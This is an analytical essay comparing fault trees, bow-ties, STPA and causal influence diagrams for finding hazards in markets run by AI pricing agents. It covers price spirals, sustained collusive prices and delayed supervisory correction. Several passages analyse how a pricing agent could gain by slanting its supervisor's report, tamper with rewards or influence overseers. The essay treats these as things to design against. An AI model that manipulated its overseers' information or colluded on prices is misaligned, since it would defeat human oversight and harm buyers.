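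An analyst can still include the price spiral in a fault tree by stating it as a fixed condition. On Amazon, the two sellers' factors multiplied to about 1.268, so the prices rose by roughly 27% with every round. A cut set for the spiral would have three members: the two factors multiply to more than one, seller A has no upper limit on its price, and seller B has none either. This cut set is correct, and it is useful because it shows that a limit at either seller would stop the climb. However, the analyst has to multiply the factors before recording the result in the tree, and nothing in the procedure for drawing the tree would lead anyone to do that.

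Another mismatch is that an additional failure can never prevent the top event in a standard fault tree, whereas a crash in bordeebook's program in March 2011 would have prevented the spiral. Ruijters and Stoelinga call such a tree coherent, meaning that if a set of basic events causes the top event, so does every larger set that includes it. They point out that some real systems aren't like this. For example, a failed safety valve and a working pump can together cause an explosion, but a failed pump always prevents it. Some extended fault trees have a NOT gate for such cases, although the older handbook tradition treats the need for one as a possible sign of a modelling mistake. A failure will often prevent hazards that arise from parts working as designed, because those hazards depend on the parts working.

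Incentives are hard to show in a fault tree for a different reason. For sustained high prices, the analyst could join "A does not undercut B" and "B does not undercut A" with an AND gate, but the gate shows only that both happen. In the experiments with language-model agents, prices stayed high partly because the agents gave weight to future profits, so each agent's restraint made sense given how the other was likely to respond. If the analyst treats the two events as independent and multiplies their probabilities, the answer will be far too low. A beta factor could correct the number, but it would not explain the agents' restraint, and a supervisor would need that explanation to know what to change.

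A fault tree can miss gradual loosening of controls because Stamatelatos and colleagues intend it as a snapshot of one configuration at one time. An analyst could still redraw the tree every few months and compare the cut sets. In January, a harmful price at one seller might require the agent to err, the checking program to miss the error, and the supervisor not to freeze the price. By June the firm has exempted sale items from checking, so for those items the first and last events are enough. By December the supervisor no longer looks at small price changes, so a small harmful change to a sale item requires only the agent's error. The shrinking cut sets would show the decline, but only if someone keeps redrawing the tree, which a firm that is neglecting supervision probably isn't doing.

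### What dynamic fault trees repair

Ordinary fault trees also don't represent the order in which failures happen. Stamatelatos and colleagues illustrate this with a main unit, a spare, and a switch that brings the spare into use. The system stops if the switch breaks before the main unit does, but keeps running if the switch breaks afterwards, because the spare is already in use. Both sequences contain the same two failures, so an ordinary AND gate can't distinguish them.

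Dynamic fault trees have extra gates for such cases. A priority-AND gate is triggered only if its inputs occur in a set order. In the market, an alarm prompts a supervisor to look at a price, but the supervisor gets no warning if the alarm breaks before an agent misprices. Suppose that, at constant rates, an agent misprices on average once in 100 days and the alarm breaks on average once in 400 days, and that nobody notices a broken alarm. The probability that the alarm breaks before the first mispricing is (1/400) ÷ (1/100 + 1/400) = 0.2.

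With this gate, the calculated figure can improve when the agent gets worse, a property Ruijters and Stoelinga describe in general terms. If the agent becomes ten times worse and misprices once in ten days, the same calculation gives about 0.024. The figure improves because a bad agent is likely to make its first error while the alarm still works. The arithmetic is right, but anyone who took the figure as a measure of the agent's safety would wrongly conclude that the worse agent was safer.

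A functional dependency gate makes several events happen when one trigger event does. It suits the shared base model, since a faulty update can disable both agents at once. It can also represent some loops, such as Stamatelatos and colleagues' example of a power system and a cooling system that each need the other to work, so if either fails, the other does too. The gate still doesn't cover the price spiral, because the loop between power and cooling is harmless until one of them fails, and in the spiral neither program fails.

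Spare gates represent backups that take over in turn. If the two firms share one stand-in supervisor and a single event leaves both without their own, the gate doesn't determine which firm gets the stand-in. Ruijters and Stoelinga note that software tools settle such ties differently, so two analysts with the same tree may get different results.

Dynamic gates therefore help most with late correction, but only with part of it. They can represent an alarm that broke before the supervisor needed it, but they can't by themselves represent a supervisor who responds correctly to the alarm and takes an hour to do so while the agent changes prices every minute. To represent that delay, the analyst has to put the time limit into the wording of an event or use a more specialised extension with explicit timing. The usual output of a fault tree is a cut set, which lists events without their order, so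 analysts of dynamic trees use "cut sequences" instead, which keep the order.

### Do they see only component failures?

Leveson, like Carlucci and colleagues, objects more broadly that fault trees and bow-ties are tools for finding broken components. She argues that software causes losses by doing exactly what its developers intended in circumstances where that is unsafe, rather than by breaking as a valve does. In her view, attempts to extend the older methods to software have not succeeded in practice. Carlucci and colleagues considered both notations for their study of the AI coding agent and set them aside because both trace harm to the failure of individual parts and assume a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have. They did not try either notation on the agent, so their study did not test these objections.

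The rules for drawing fault trees are more permissive than the objection implies. Stamatelatos and colleagues say that the faults in a tree may be hardware failures, human errors, software errors or "any other pertinent events". They also distinguish faults from failures. In their example, a drawbridge opens because the attendant gave the command at the wrong moment. The bridge did what it was supposed to do, so it did not fail, but its opening is a fault and belongs in the tree. Their rules also require the analyst to assume that a component works normally if its normal working helps a harmful sequence along. Analysts can use a house-shaped symbol for an expected event that is not a fault.

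An analyst could use these rules to draw a fault tree for the explosion at Moerdijk. The top event is the reactor bursting. Below it, an AND gate joins two conditions: a reaction produces gas faster than the relief devices can release it, and the main gas outlet is closed. The outlet is closed because the liquid level is too high and the protection system responds as designed.

The main obstacle to finding the hazard at Moerdijk was that designers and operators believed a runaway reaction was impossible. Leveson reports that tests had originally shown the catalyst to be non-reactive with ethylbenzene, the liquid the operators used to warm the reactor. The composition of the catalyst later changed, but nobody repeated the tests. Analysts include in a fault tree only the causes they consider realistic, so they would have left this reaction out. A different diagram might not have helped, but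 a method that made people list their assumptions and check whether each still held might have.

However, other parts of the same handbook support the critics. Stamatelatos and colleagues list ground rules that past analysts have used to keep trees manageable, and several exclude the kinds of cause that worry Leveson. Analysts generally leave out conditions outside the design. They also leave out human errors of commission, in which someone does something unforeseen instead of omitting a step, because there is almost no limit to what a person might do. The same reasoning would exclude much of what a general-purpose AI agent might do. Academic usage is narrower still, and Ruijters and Stoelinga describe the events at the bottom of the tree as component failures.

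Wanting a probability pushes analysts in the same direction. They can look up a valve's failure rate, but a design flaw, such as two pricing rules that compound, is either there or not and has no failure rate. That makes it awkward to include when the analyst has to produce a probability for the top event. Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend modelling to the level at which good data exist, which is sound advice for estimating a probability but poor advice for discovering new hazards. Ericson (1999), in a tutorial favourable to fault trees, calls it a misconception that they are a hazard analysis. He says they are for finding the root causes of an event the analyst has already chosen.

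The charge is therefore too strong as a description of what the symbols allow, since a basic event can be a design flaw, a bad instruction or a missing price limit. It is closer to the truth about what analysts usually include, but that depends on data, ground rules and habit, which a team could change without altering the notation. Other limits would remain. A fault tree cannot contain loops, and each event in it either happens or doesn't, so there is no intermediate state for supervision that is slightly weaker than last month.

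Bow-ties have looser rules than fault trees. A threat can be anything that leads to the central event, including a price spiral, and the analyst must then name something that would stop it. But a bow-tie doesn't require the analyst to trace the event back to its causes step by step, so a team can write "pricing error" as a threat and move on to the barriers without asking how the error would happen.

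### Counting barriers and causes in a water system

In a case study, *Comparison of STPA and Bow-tie Method Outcomes*, Merrett and colleagues (2019) compared a bow-tie with STPA, the method that Leveson advocates. They applied both to an automated system that manages water quality in a small hydroponics installation, to find requirements for its design and testing. The bow-tie gave them 22 preventive barriers and 7 recovery barriers. STPA gave them 204 causal factors, from which they derived 94 countermeasures for the software, hardware and user instructions.

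STPA's 94 countermeasures are the nearest equivalent to the 29 barriers, a ratio of about three to one. Comparing the barriers with STPA's 204 causal factors gives a ratio of about seven to one, but this is misleading because a causal factor is a reason why something might go wrong, while a barrier is a measure against it.

The number of barriers and the number of STPA results are hard to compare, because Merrett and colleagues describe the barriers as broad requirements and the STPA results as specific. The CCPS defines an active barrier as including a way to detect the problem, a way to decide and a way to act. If all 29 barriers were active and an analyst counted the three parts separately, the total would be 87, close to the STPA figure, with no new information about the water. A difference of this size could therefore come from how the analysts divided up their findings, though the calculation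 doesn't show that the two lists have the same content.

Specific results still have some value, because a programmer can do more with an instruction about one sensor reading than with a general requirement to prevent user error. But a long list takes longer to check, and the total doesn't show how many of the 204 factors could plausibly have led to a loss.

Merrett and colleagues' comparison of the contents of the two analyses is more informative than the counts. STPA identified several hazards that had no visible connection with any barrier in the bow-tie, as one would expect if the methods direct analysts' attention to different things. The bow-tie separated measures that prevent a harmful event from measures that help afterwards. It showed 22 barriers of the first kind and only 7 of the second, so a designer could easily see that most of the protection would not help once the event had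 happened.

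## What does an STPA control structure show and hide?

Analysts using STPA start from the people and machines meant to keep a system safe, rather than from one unwanted event, and ask when each of their commands would be dangerous.

### Safety as a control problem

In STAMP, the accident model behind STPA, Leveson treats safety as the enforcement of constraints on a system's behaviour, such as a maximum pressure in a reactor. A loss occurs when interactions among the system's parts violate a constraint. She therefore defines risk by how well the controls can enforce the constraints, and leaves out the probability of failures.

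Leveson and Thomas argue that engineers can study a system's parts separately and combine the results only if each part behaves the same alone as in the whole and no feedback loops connect the parts. Two pricing programs that respond to each other's prices form a feedback loop, so they don't meet the second condition.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (2025), one of several recent applications of STPA to AI, notes that the method works as well for other things stakeholders want to avoid as it does for injuries, so it suits a market in which the losses are mostly financial.

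The basic unit of an STPA control structure is the control loop. A controller, which may be a person, a program or an organisation, gives commands (control actions) to a controlled process and receives feedback about it. The controller also has a process model, which is its belief about the current state of the process. In software this may be only a few stored variables. A control algorithm, or a person's judgement, uses that belief to select the next command.

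Leveson and Thomas's account of the Mars Polar Lander shows why the process model matters. The lander's software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. When the legs unfolded during the descent, the movement set off the sensors. The sensors and the software worked as their designers had specified, but the software's process model changed to "landed" and the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

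People can have faulty process models too. Leveson reports that the operators at Moerdijk had no display of how fast the temperature was rising. They believed the reactor was warming up too slowly, so they added heat.

### The four steps, applied to one seller

In step 1, analysts list the losses and hazards and set the boundary between the system and its environment. For seller A, the hazards are that a harmful price is displayed and that a supervisor can no longer restrain the agent. Thomas (2020), in *Introduction to STPA*, inverts each hazard to get a constraint, such as that no harmful price may be displayed.

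In step 2, they draw the control structure. With only seller A inside the boundary, it could look like this:

```
                      Supervisor
    freeze prices,     |     ^     the agent's
    lift the freeze    v     |     daily report
                     Pricing agent   <--- from outside: rival's prices,
    set price          |     ^            suppliers' notices
                       v     |     sales, current prices
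                   Seller A's price list
```

In step 3, analysts ask four questions about each command. Carlucci and colleagues point out that a command is unsafe only in particular contexts, so every answer has to include the context.

| Question: is there a hazard if the command is... | Unsafe control action for "freeze prices" |
|---|---|
| not given? | The supervisor does not freeze prices while the agent is raising them to a harmful level |
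| given? | The supervisor freezes prices when a harmful price is already on display, which keeps it there |
| too early, too late or out of order? | The supervisor freezes prices hours after a harmful price appears, when buyers have already paid it |
| stopped too soon or applied too long? | The supervisor lifts the freeze before anyone has corrected the agent, or keeps it on after costs have risen, so that the firm sells at a loss |

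The second answer is easy to overlook because a freeze sounds protective. If a freeze only stops further changes, a supervisor who froze the price of *The Making of a Fly* at its peak would have kept it there. The firm should therefore make a freeze also restore the last price that a person approved. In a bow-tie, the freeze is a recovery barrier, so an analyst would ask whether it works but would have less reason to ask whether it could do harm.

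The third answer is late correction. Thomas has a template for turning such an answer into a requirement, in this case that the supervisor shall freeze prices within a set number of minutes after a harmful price appears. Somebody still has to supply that number, because the control structure doesn't show what it should be.

In step 4, analysts work out how each unsafe control action could come about, and how a safe command could fail to take effect. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, sorts these loss scenarios into four classes:

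- The controller has adequate feedback and acts unsafely anyway.
- The feedback is wrong, missing or late.
- The process does not receive the command as the controller gave it.
- The process behaves unsafely whatever command it receives.

He tells analysts to look for causes that involve a failure and for causes that don't.

Suppose seller A's agent can change prices every minute but reports to its supervisor only once a day, at 6 p.m. At 9:05 one morning, it misprices a book. The supervisor's process model is still based on the previous day's report, so for nearly nine hours the supervisor believes that prices are normal, then freezes them within a minute of reading the new report. The freeze was late because the report, though accurate and on schedule, came hours after the error. An immediate alert would solve the problem.

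In a second scenario, the supervisor sees the harmful price at once, but the firm requires the sales director to approve every freeze because freezes reduce sales. The director is in a meeting until noon. An alert would not help, because the delay comes from the approval procedure, not from poor feedback. The firm could let the supervisor freeze prices first and justify it afterwards.

*Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) gives an example of another cause of delay. An operator has to approve plans for a fleet of drones, but the fleet's software revises its plan so often that the operator is always reviewing a new version. By the time the operator approves a plan, it no longer serves the mission. The same could happen to a supervisor who had to approve a pricing agent's changes.

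The STPA procedure requires analysts to consider timing for every command, whereas a fault tree includes a delay only if the analyst thinks of it.

### The other six test hazards

The table shows what an analyst could record for the remaining test hazards, first with only seller A inside the boundary and then with both sellers and the marketplace operator inside it.

| Test hazard | Seller A only | Both sellers and the marketplace operator |
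|---|---|---|
| Single error | Agent A sets a harmful price | The same, and the operator does not suspend the offer |
| Shared error | Agent A misreads the notice; agent B's error is out of sight | Two unsafe commands, with no arrow for the common base model |
| Price spiral | An unusual input from outside | No controller limits how far the sellers drive up each other's prices |
| Sustained high prices | Agent A does not lower its price, with no reason for it | Neither agent lowers its price, with no reason for it |
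| Influence on the supervisor | The supervisor's only feedback comes from the agent | The same |
| Gradual loosening | Single exceptions that last too long | The same |

The control structure makes the agent's influence on the supervisor especially easy to spot. The only arrow leading up to the supervisor comes from the agent that the supervisor is meant to restrain. An analyst considering how this feedback could be inadequate will probably ask who writes the report. The obvious fix is to add a second arrow, directly from the price list to the supervisor.

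The shared error is harder to show, because the base model doesn't command anything and so has no box. The analyst could add the company that develops the model as a controller that updates both agents. In a fault tree, the analyst only has to enter the same event twice.

To show gradual loosening, the diagram needs another controller above the supervisor, such as a manager who grants exemptions from price checks. Analysts who ask the four questions can then find that an exemption for a sale might stay in force after the sale ends. But if every exemption is reasonable when the manager grants it, no single command is unsafe, and the hazard comes from the number of exemptions. Leveson proposes recording the assumptions behind an analysis and using them as early warnings. One assumption here would be that the supervisor has time to read every report. Someone still has to check these assumptions,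 although checking a short list takes less work than redrawing a fault tree.

### Where the boundary goes

If the boundary contains only seller A, seller B's price is an outside disturbance. The analyst might still notice that agent A could set a harmful price by following an absurd rival price, and recommend that it ignore strange prices. Suppose the firm makes agent A reject any rival price that is more than double the previous day's. In 2011 the prices rose by about 27% a day, so they would have doubled every three days without triggering this filter. An upper limit on seller A's own price would have worked, and a good analyst might recommend one anyway. But the analyst would have no way to discover the loop, because half of it is outside the diagram.

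When the boundary includes the marketplace operator, the diagram has a controller that receives both sellers' prices and can suspend an offer. The first of the four questions now leads to an unsafe control action, in which the operator does not suspend an offer whose price has become absurd. The price spiral appears as a missing control. Leveson and Thomas describe air traffic control as the solution to a similar problem. If every airline flew whenever and wherever suited it best, too many aircraft might try to land at Heathrow at five in the afternoon, so a controller above the airlines has to coordinate them.

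Even the wider analysis shows only that no limit would stop an absurd price, whatever its cause. To find the mechanism and see that such a price is coming, the analyst still has to multiply the two sellers' factors.

STPA leaves the choice of boundary to the analyst. Guidance from the Eclipse Foundation, an open-source software organisation, calls the system an abstraction that defines the scope of the analysis. In one of Thomas's exercises, the analysts draw the boundary around a chemical plant because that is where they can get information and fix problems. This is sensible for a plant, but if both sellers do the same, each will draw the boundary around its own firm, dividing the market in the way that Leveson and Thomas warn against. The spiral will then be missing from both analyses, however carefully the sellers do them.

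The same problem arises outside markets. *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019) deals with vehicles that have to coordinate on the road even though different companies may have designed them. Someone with access to several companies' designs, such as a regulator, is better placed to draw the wider diagram than any one of them.

### Peers, incentives and magnitudes

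A wider boundary doesn't solve everything, partly because a control structure is a hierarchy. VTT, the Finnish research centre, says control actions go to a controlled process or to a controller with less authority, and it places whatever has more authority nearer the top. Neither pricing agent commands the other, so no control action runs between them. An analyst can draw a sideways arrow for information, but the four questions apply only to commands. The analyst could also include agent B in the context of agent A's command, as in "agent A raises its price when agent B will follow", but would have to think of B's reaction unprompted.

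Incentives have only a small place in the model. Thomas's list of reasons for an unsafe command includes the controller's responsibilities, such as the end state it is supposed to bring about, so an analyst could write that agent A is responsible for the year's profit. But a control structure has no symbols for working out what follows from this responsibility, which depends on how agent B would respond to a price cut and how much weight agent A gives to future sales. The structure also shows that the agent can shape the supervisor's report, but not whether it would gain by doing so.

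The arrows also don't show how large an effect is. If bordeebook had added only 0.1% to its rival's price instead of 27%, each round of repricing would have multiplied the prices by 0.9983 × 1.001, or about 0.9993, and they would have drifted slowly down. The control structure would have been the same. When Leveson (2003) applied an early version of STPA to a public water system, she modelled the static structure separately and added system dynamics models, which simulate how quantities affect each other over time.

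STPA also has no built-in way to rank the unsafe control actions it identifies, or to show which are likely. Other engineers have tried to add a ranking. *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (2025), a case study on electric aircraft that take off vertically, cites an earlier proposal to borrow risk priority numbers, the scores used in FMEA. These scores make a long list more manageable, but they bring back the estimates of likelihood that Leveson left out of her definition of risk.

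### Teams of controllers

Kopeikin and colleagues address part of the difficulty with peer controllers. They argue that STAMP does not fully define what happens when controllers work as a team, and they describe nine kinds of interaction that analysts should consider. In some, two controllers share authority over the same thing or transfer that authority to each other. In others, the hierarchy changes while the system is running, or controllers join and leave. They sorted 101 interactions from the aerospace literature and found that designs not yet in service involved more of these complications than systems already in use, although they caution that the sample is not representative.

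Kopeikin's *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (2024), an MIT thesis supervised by Leveson, develops this into a method called STPA-Teaming. Analysts add the nine interactions to the control structure, then search for unsafe combinations of commands, including gaps, overlaps, handovers and mismatches in authority.

Kopeikin and colleagues illustrate the search with two controllers that can each give the same two commands. Each controller either gives or withholds each command, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. For timing, they take one command from each controller and ask whether the start or end of the first comes before or after the start or end of the second, which gives another eight cases.

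Suppose seller A's supervisor has a deputy, and both can freeze prices and lift a freeze. In one of the 16 combinations, neither acts while a harmful price is on display, perhaps because each expects the other to. In another, one freezes prices and the other lifts the freeze. An analyst who examines each person's commands separately might think of these cases, but one with the full list has to consider them.

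The list grows quickly. Three controllers with five commands each have 2¹⁵, or 32,768, combinations of commands given and withheld. Kopeikin's thesis therefore includes an algorithm that uses abstraction to keep the number manageable and automates part of the work.

Kopeikin and colleagues' classification can be applied to rival sellers, although they are hardly a team, because it includes controllers with mixed or opposed motives and controllers that meet "in the field" without a common designer. An analyst could treat the prices available to buyers as the shared process and "lower the price" as each agent's command. With two agents, there are then only four combinations. Sustained high prices are the combination in which neither agent lowers its price, although both prices are far above cost. Listing the combinations prompts the analyst to consider this case, which standard STPA does not,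 but it doesn't explain why neither agent would lower its price. The timing cases don't capture the price spiral, because they put two commands in order only once, while the spiral repeats the same two commands with a growing effect.

In the thesis's case study of crewed aircraft operating with uncrewed ones, STPA-Teaming revealed causal factors that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had not included. This is encouraging, but it is hard to know how much is due to the method, because a second analysis of any system may well find something new, and the method's inventor is likely to use it better than most people would.

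Like STPA-Teaming, STPA-Coordination (Pennington, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) extends STPA. It is a way to analyse how decision-makers coordinate across several connected systems.

### Does STPA find everything the older methods find?

Leveson and Thomas write that in all the evaluations that compared STPA with older methods, STPA found every causal scenario the older methods found, and many more. If this holds generally, an analyst could give up fault trees and bow-ties without missing any causes they would have found.

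In STAMP, component failures are one way in which control can be inadequate, and Thomas's version of step 4 includes an explicit prompt to look for causes that involve a failure. Analysts can therefore represent a misplaced decimal point in the model, and the prompt can lead them to it.

However, the claim is useful only if "found" means that a competent team that had never seen the fault tree would find the same causes with STPA. The word could also mean that analysts can rewrite any cause from a fault tree as an STPA scenario after they have seen it. This is nearly always possible, because one class of scenario covers any process that misbehaves regardless of its commands. But a category that broad does little to bring particular causes to mind, much like the branch for "all other problems" on the psychologists' fault tree.

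For that to be true, the STPA team would need a boundary at least as wide as the other team's. The marketplace operator's bow-tie can include the price spiral as a threat, but seller A's control structure can't. The STPA team would also need to go into as much detail as the other team, because "the agent sets a harmful price" is not the same finding as "the agent misreads an ambiguous notice".

The claim would also have to be limited to single causes. The fault tree for both sellers shows that two independent errors on the same day are enough to leave buyers with no reasonable price. An analyst using standard STPA lists both errors but has no step for working out which combinations of errors are sufficient.

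Thomas reports in his slides that, in every project that tried his new procedure for step 4 over eight years, it led to scenarios and causes that people had previously overlooked. This is evidence for the new procedure, but it also implies that earlier STPA analyses missed things. That doesn't contradict the claim that STPA finds everything older methods find, because those methods may have missed the same things. But it does mean that nobody can defend the claim by arguing that an STPA search is complete.

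The claim then depends on the comparisons, and it would be false if a good fault-tree team found even one cause that a good STPA team missed. For some of the evaluations, the handbook refers readers to presentations at MIT's own STPA workshops. Leveson wrote in 2026 that very few scientific comparisons between STPA and HAZOP exist, and that published ones often compare expert HAZOP teams with STPA beginners. Inexperience would tend to make STPA look worse than it is, so that flaw doesn't count against the claim, but with so few good comparisons, it is hard to accept a claim about all causes and all older methods.

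## What does a causal influence diagram show and hide?

A causal influence diagram represents what an agent can affect, what it knows and what it is trying to increase, so analysts can use it to look for a motive for seller A's pricing agent to slant the report its supervisor relies on. An STPA control structure shows that the agent writes the report, but not whether it would gain by slanting it.

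Decision analysts have used influence diagrams for decades to help people make better choices. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) instead uses them to predict how an AI system trained to pursue a particular objective will behave.

### Nodes, links and incentives

A decision node, usually a square, stands for a choice the agent makes, such as a price. A chance node, usually a circle, stands for anything else that can vary, such as a supplier's costs. A utility node, usually a diamond, stands for a quantity the agent tries to increase. No arrow leaves a utility node, and no path of arrows leads back to its own start.

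The meaning of an arrow depends on where it ends. An arrow into a chance or utility node is a causal link, so changing the first variable can change the second. An arrow into a decision node is an information link, which means the agent knows the variable's value when it decides. An analyst who leaves out an information link is therefore claiming that the agent decides without knowing that value.

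A variable has value of information if the agent could do better by observing it before deciding. To test for this, the analyst adds an information link from the variable to the decision, then checks whether the variable could still provide information about the utility, given the decision and everything else the agent observes. Under the rules for this check, information can pass along a chain of arrows or between two effects of a common cause, unless the agent already knows the variable in the middle. It can't pass between two causes of a common effect unless the agent knows that effect or a variable downstream of it.

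Everitt and colleagues illustrate the test with a program that predicts applicants' university grades and can see their gender and high school. In their example, race affects which school a student attends, the school affects the student's education and therefore the grade, and gender affects none of these. The school has value of information, but gender doesn't. Race doesn't either, because it adds nothing once the program knows the school. But the prediction still depends on race through the school, so an agent can respond to a variable it doesn't need to observe. Everitt and colleagues call this a response incentive and have a separate test for it.

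An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if it can affect its own utility by influencing that variable. An analyst can test for this by checking whether a path of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to a utility node. For example, a program that recommends posts may change a user's opinions, which affect how often the user clicks. If the program's objective is clicks, it may have an incentive to influence those opinions. The user's earlier opinions also affect clicks, but no path leads to them from the program's decision, so the program has no instrumental control incentive on them.

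Everitt and colleagues prove that both tests are sound and complete. If a diagram fails either test, no choice of numbers can produce the incentive that test checks for. If it passes, some choice of numbers would produce the incentive, but the real numbers may not. For example, if the supervisor never reads the report, the agent has no reason to slant it, even if the diagram passes the test.

The proofs assume that the agent makes a single decision and chooses the best available policy. An analyst can reduce a series of decisions to one by specifying in advance how the agent will make the later ones, which becomes important when the sellers meet repeatedly. The control test also requires the arrows to represent real causes, so the analyst must know how the variables affect each other.

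### The agent's influence on its supervisor

Suppose seller A's firm rewards its agent partly for profit and partly for the supervisor's rating of the agent's daily report. The agent's decision covers both the day's prices and the wording of the report.

```
Agent's decision ──> Report ──> Supervisor's approval ──> Reward
       │                                                    ^
       └───────────────────> Profit ────────────────────────┘
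```

The top row is a path from the decision to the reward that passes through the report and the approval, so the agent may have an incentive to control both.

The firm might respond by removing the link from approval to reward, so that the reward depends only on profit. In this diagram, the report and the approval would then no longer affect the reward, so the agent would have no incentive to control them.

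However, the supervisor can also freeze prices, and a freeze affects profit. If the analyst adds an arrow from the supervisor's approval to profit, the path returns by a longer route, from decision to report, approval, profit and then reward. The agent would gain from a report that discourages the supervisor from freezing profitable prices. An analyst who forgot this arrow would have declared the redesign safe.

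The firm could instead have a separate program produce the report directly from the price list. The agent's prices would still appear in the report and affect approval, so the test would still show a possible incentive to control approval. But the firm wants the agent to win approval by setting reasonable prices, and the test doesn't distinguish good ways of winning approval from bad ones unless the analyst draws them separately. If the diagram has one node for prices and another for wording, the analyst can see that the new report removes only the path through wording.

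*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applies the same idea to the problem of stopping AI agents from interfering with their own rewards. Most of its design principles keep sensitive variables off the causal paths by which an agent can increase its reward.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applies the control test to a training method. In ordinary reinforcement learning, where developers train an agent by rewarding its actions, each action gives the agent a control incentive over all later states and rewards. The agent can therefore gain by setting up a trick that brings reward several steps later. Under this method, the reward for each action consists only of its immediate reward and an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be in future. The paper proves that this removes the incentive to control later states and rewards. The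 agent still has an incentive to influence the overseer, for example by making a human rater think that an action will turn out well.

A firm that trained its pricing agent this way would remove one reason for the agent to spend weeks building its supervisor's trust and then exploit that trust later, but the agent would still have a reason to slant today's report.

### Several agents in one diagram

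*Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2003) extends the notation to several agents by assigning each decision and utility node to one of them. Analysts then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy.

Koller and Milch call one decision strategically relevant to another if an agent needs to know how the first will be made to choose the best option in the second. When two sellers set prices at the same time, each decision is strategically relevant to the other, because each seller's best price depends on the other's. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2021) represents these dependencies in a separate relevance graph, which can contain loops even though the influence diagram cannot. The control structure had no such link between the two pricing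 agents.

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) goes further with causal games, which add a node for the rule behind each variable, including the rule by which each agent decides. An analyst can then distinguish a change that agents know about when they choose their strategies from one they don't know about at that point.

Hammond, Fox and colleagues' main example is a market with two sellers that use pricing algorithms. British home insurers charged new customers little and raised prices at renewal, so the Financial Conduct Authority proposed that they charge new and existing customers the same. The researchers modelled two insurers with figures from the real market. A policy cost £206 to supply and was worth £296 to a customer, and switching insurer cost the customer £38 in time and trouble. They assumed 28% of customers would never switch.

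| | New customers pay | Existing customers pay | Average customer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | £206 | £244 | £52 |
| Ban on different prices | £288 or £250, depending on the firm | The same | About £23 |
| Ban, and switching costs nothing | £224 | £224 | £72 |

In the model, the ban raised renewal prices, although the regulator expected it to lower them. Once each firm had to charge everyone the same price, it did better by exploiting customers who would not leave than by competing for those who might. An analyst who assumed that firms would keep their old pricing rules would have missed the price increase. Because the model is very simple and covers only one round of pricing, it supports the general claim that a well-meant rule can backfire better than the specific claim that this ban would have.

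The incentive tests don't yet extend to such diagrams. In 2023, Hammond, Fox and colleagues described existing tests as limited to one agent and one decision. They named extending them as their priority for future work, but warned that it won't be trivial. For example, extra information never harms a single agent that decides well, but it can harm one of several agents if the others know about it.

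*Identifying reasoning patterns in games* (2012) lists patterns in multi-agent diagrams that give an agent a reason to care about its decision. In one, revealing-denying, an agent can allow or obstruct the flow of information to another. If the analyst draws the supervisor as a second agent that decides whether to freeze prices, the pricing agent's control over the report fits this pattern well.

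### Why high prices can last

Suppose each seller can set a high or a low price, with these profits per round:

| | B sets a high price | B sets a low price |
|---|---|---|
| A sets a high price | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 2, B gets 15 |
| A sets a low price | A gets 15, B gets 2 | A gets 5, B gets 5 |

In a single round, a low price is always the better choice. If B's price is high, A gets 15 with a low price and 10 with a high one. If B's price is low, A gets 5 with a low price and 2 with a high one. The same applies to B, so in the only equilibrium both set low prices. An analyst who draws one round will conclude that sustained high prices are not a hazard.

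Now suppose the sellers meet in an endless series of rounds, and both keep the price high until somebody undercuts, then keep it low forever. The discount factor δ is how much a seller values profit in the next round compared with the same profit now. At δ = 0.9, for example, a profit of 10 in the next round is worth 9 now.

A seller who keeps its price high gets 10 in every round, which is worth 10/(1 − δ) in total. A seller who undercuts gets 15 once and 5 in every later round, worth 15 + 5δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the price high is at least as good if

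10/(1 − δ) ≥ 15 + 5δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 10 ≥ 15 − 10δ, so δ must be at least 0.5. At δ = 0.9, keeping the price high is worth 100 and undercutting is worth 60. At δ = 0.3, the figures are about 14.3 and 17.1, so a seller would undercut. The threat of permanent low prices is credible because neither seller could gain by returning to a high price alone.

Each seller avoids undercutting because it would gain 5 once and then lose 5 in every later round. The fault tree, the bow-tie and the control structure did not show this reason.

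The threshold is fairly easy to meet. A firm that discounts future profit at 5% a year has a discount factor above 0.5 as long as its rival responds within about 14 years, and pricing agents can respond within minutes. But an agent instructed to maximise only today's profit has a discount factor of zero, so the threat gives it no reason to keep its price high. An analyst using this diagram would know to ask how far ahead each agent looks, which also mattered in the experiments with language-model agents.

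But drawing several rounds is not enough to expose the hazard. Suppose the analyst draws three rounds and the sellers know that the third is the last. Both will set low prices in the third round, because they have no later profits to protect. Neither then has anything to lose by undercutting in the second round, and the same reasoning applies to the first. The analyst therefore reaches the same reassuring conclusion as with the one-round diagram.

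A finite diagram can't show endless repetition, but the analyst can draw one round and add a node for each seller's future profit. At δ = 0.9, each node is worth 90 if both prices are high in that round and 45 if either is low. These figures assume that both sellers follow a strategy of permanent retaliation, so the analyst has to think of the strategy before the diagram can show that it works.

Even then, the diagram shows only that high prices can last. Low prices in every round are also an equilibrium, whatever the discount factor, and the diagram doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents will reach. Similarly, the insurance model had four kinds of equilibrium before the ban, in which 0%, 28.8%, 43.2% or 72% of customers switched insurer. Hammond, Fox and colleagues obtained a single figure of 36% by treating all four as equally likely, which is a convenient assumption rather than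 a finding about customers. To estimate how often agents settle on high prices, researchers have to simulate the agents or observe them.

### The other test hazards

An analyst can represent each of the other five hazards in some form, but the incentive tests help with only two of them.

| Test hazard | What the analyst can draw | Do the tests help? |
|---|---|---|
| Single error | A chance node for slips, with an arrow to the displayed price | No |
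| Shared error | One chance node with arrows to both agents' prices | No |
| Late correction | A freeze decision with no information link from the current price | Yes, if the supervisor is the agent under study |
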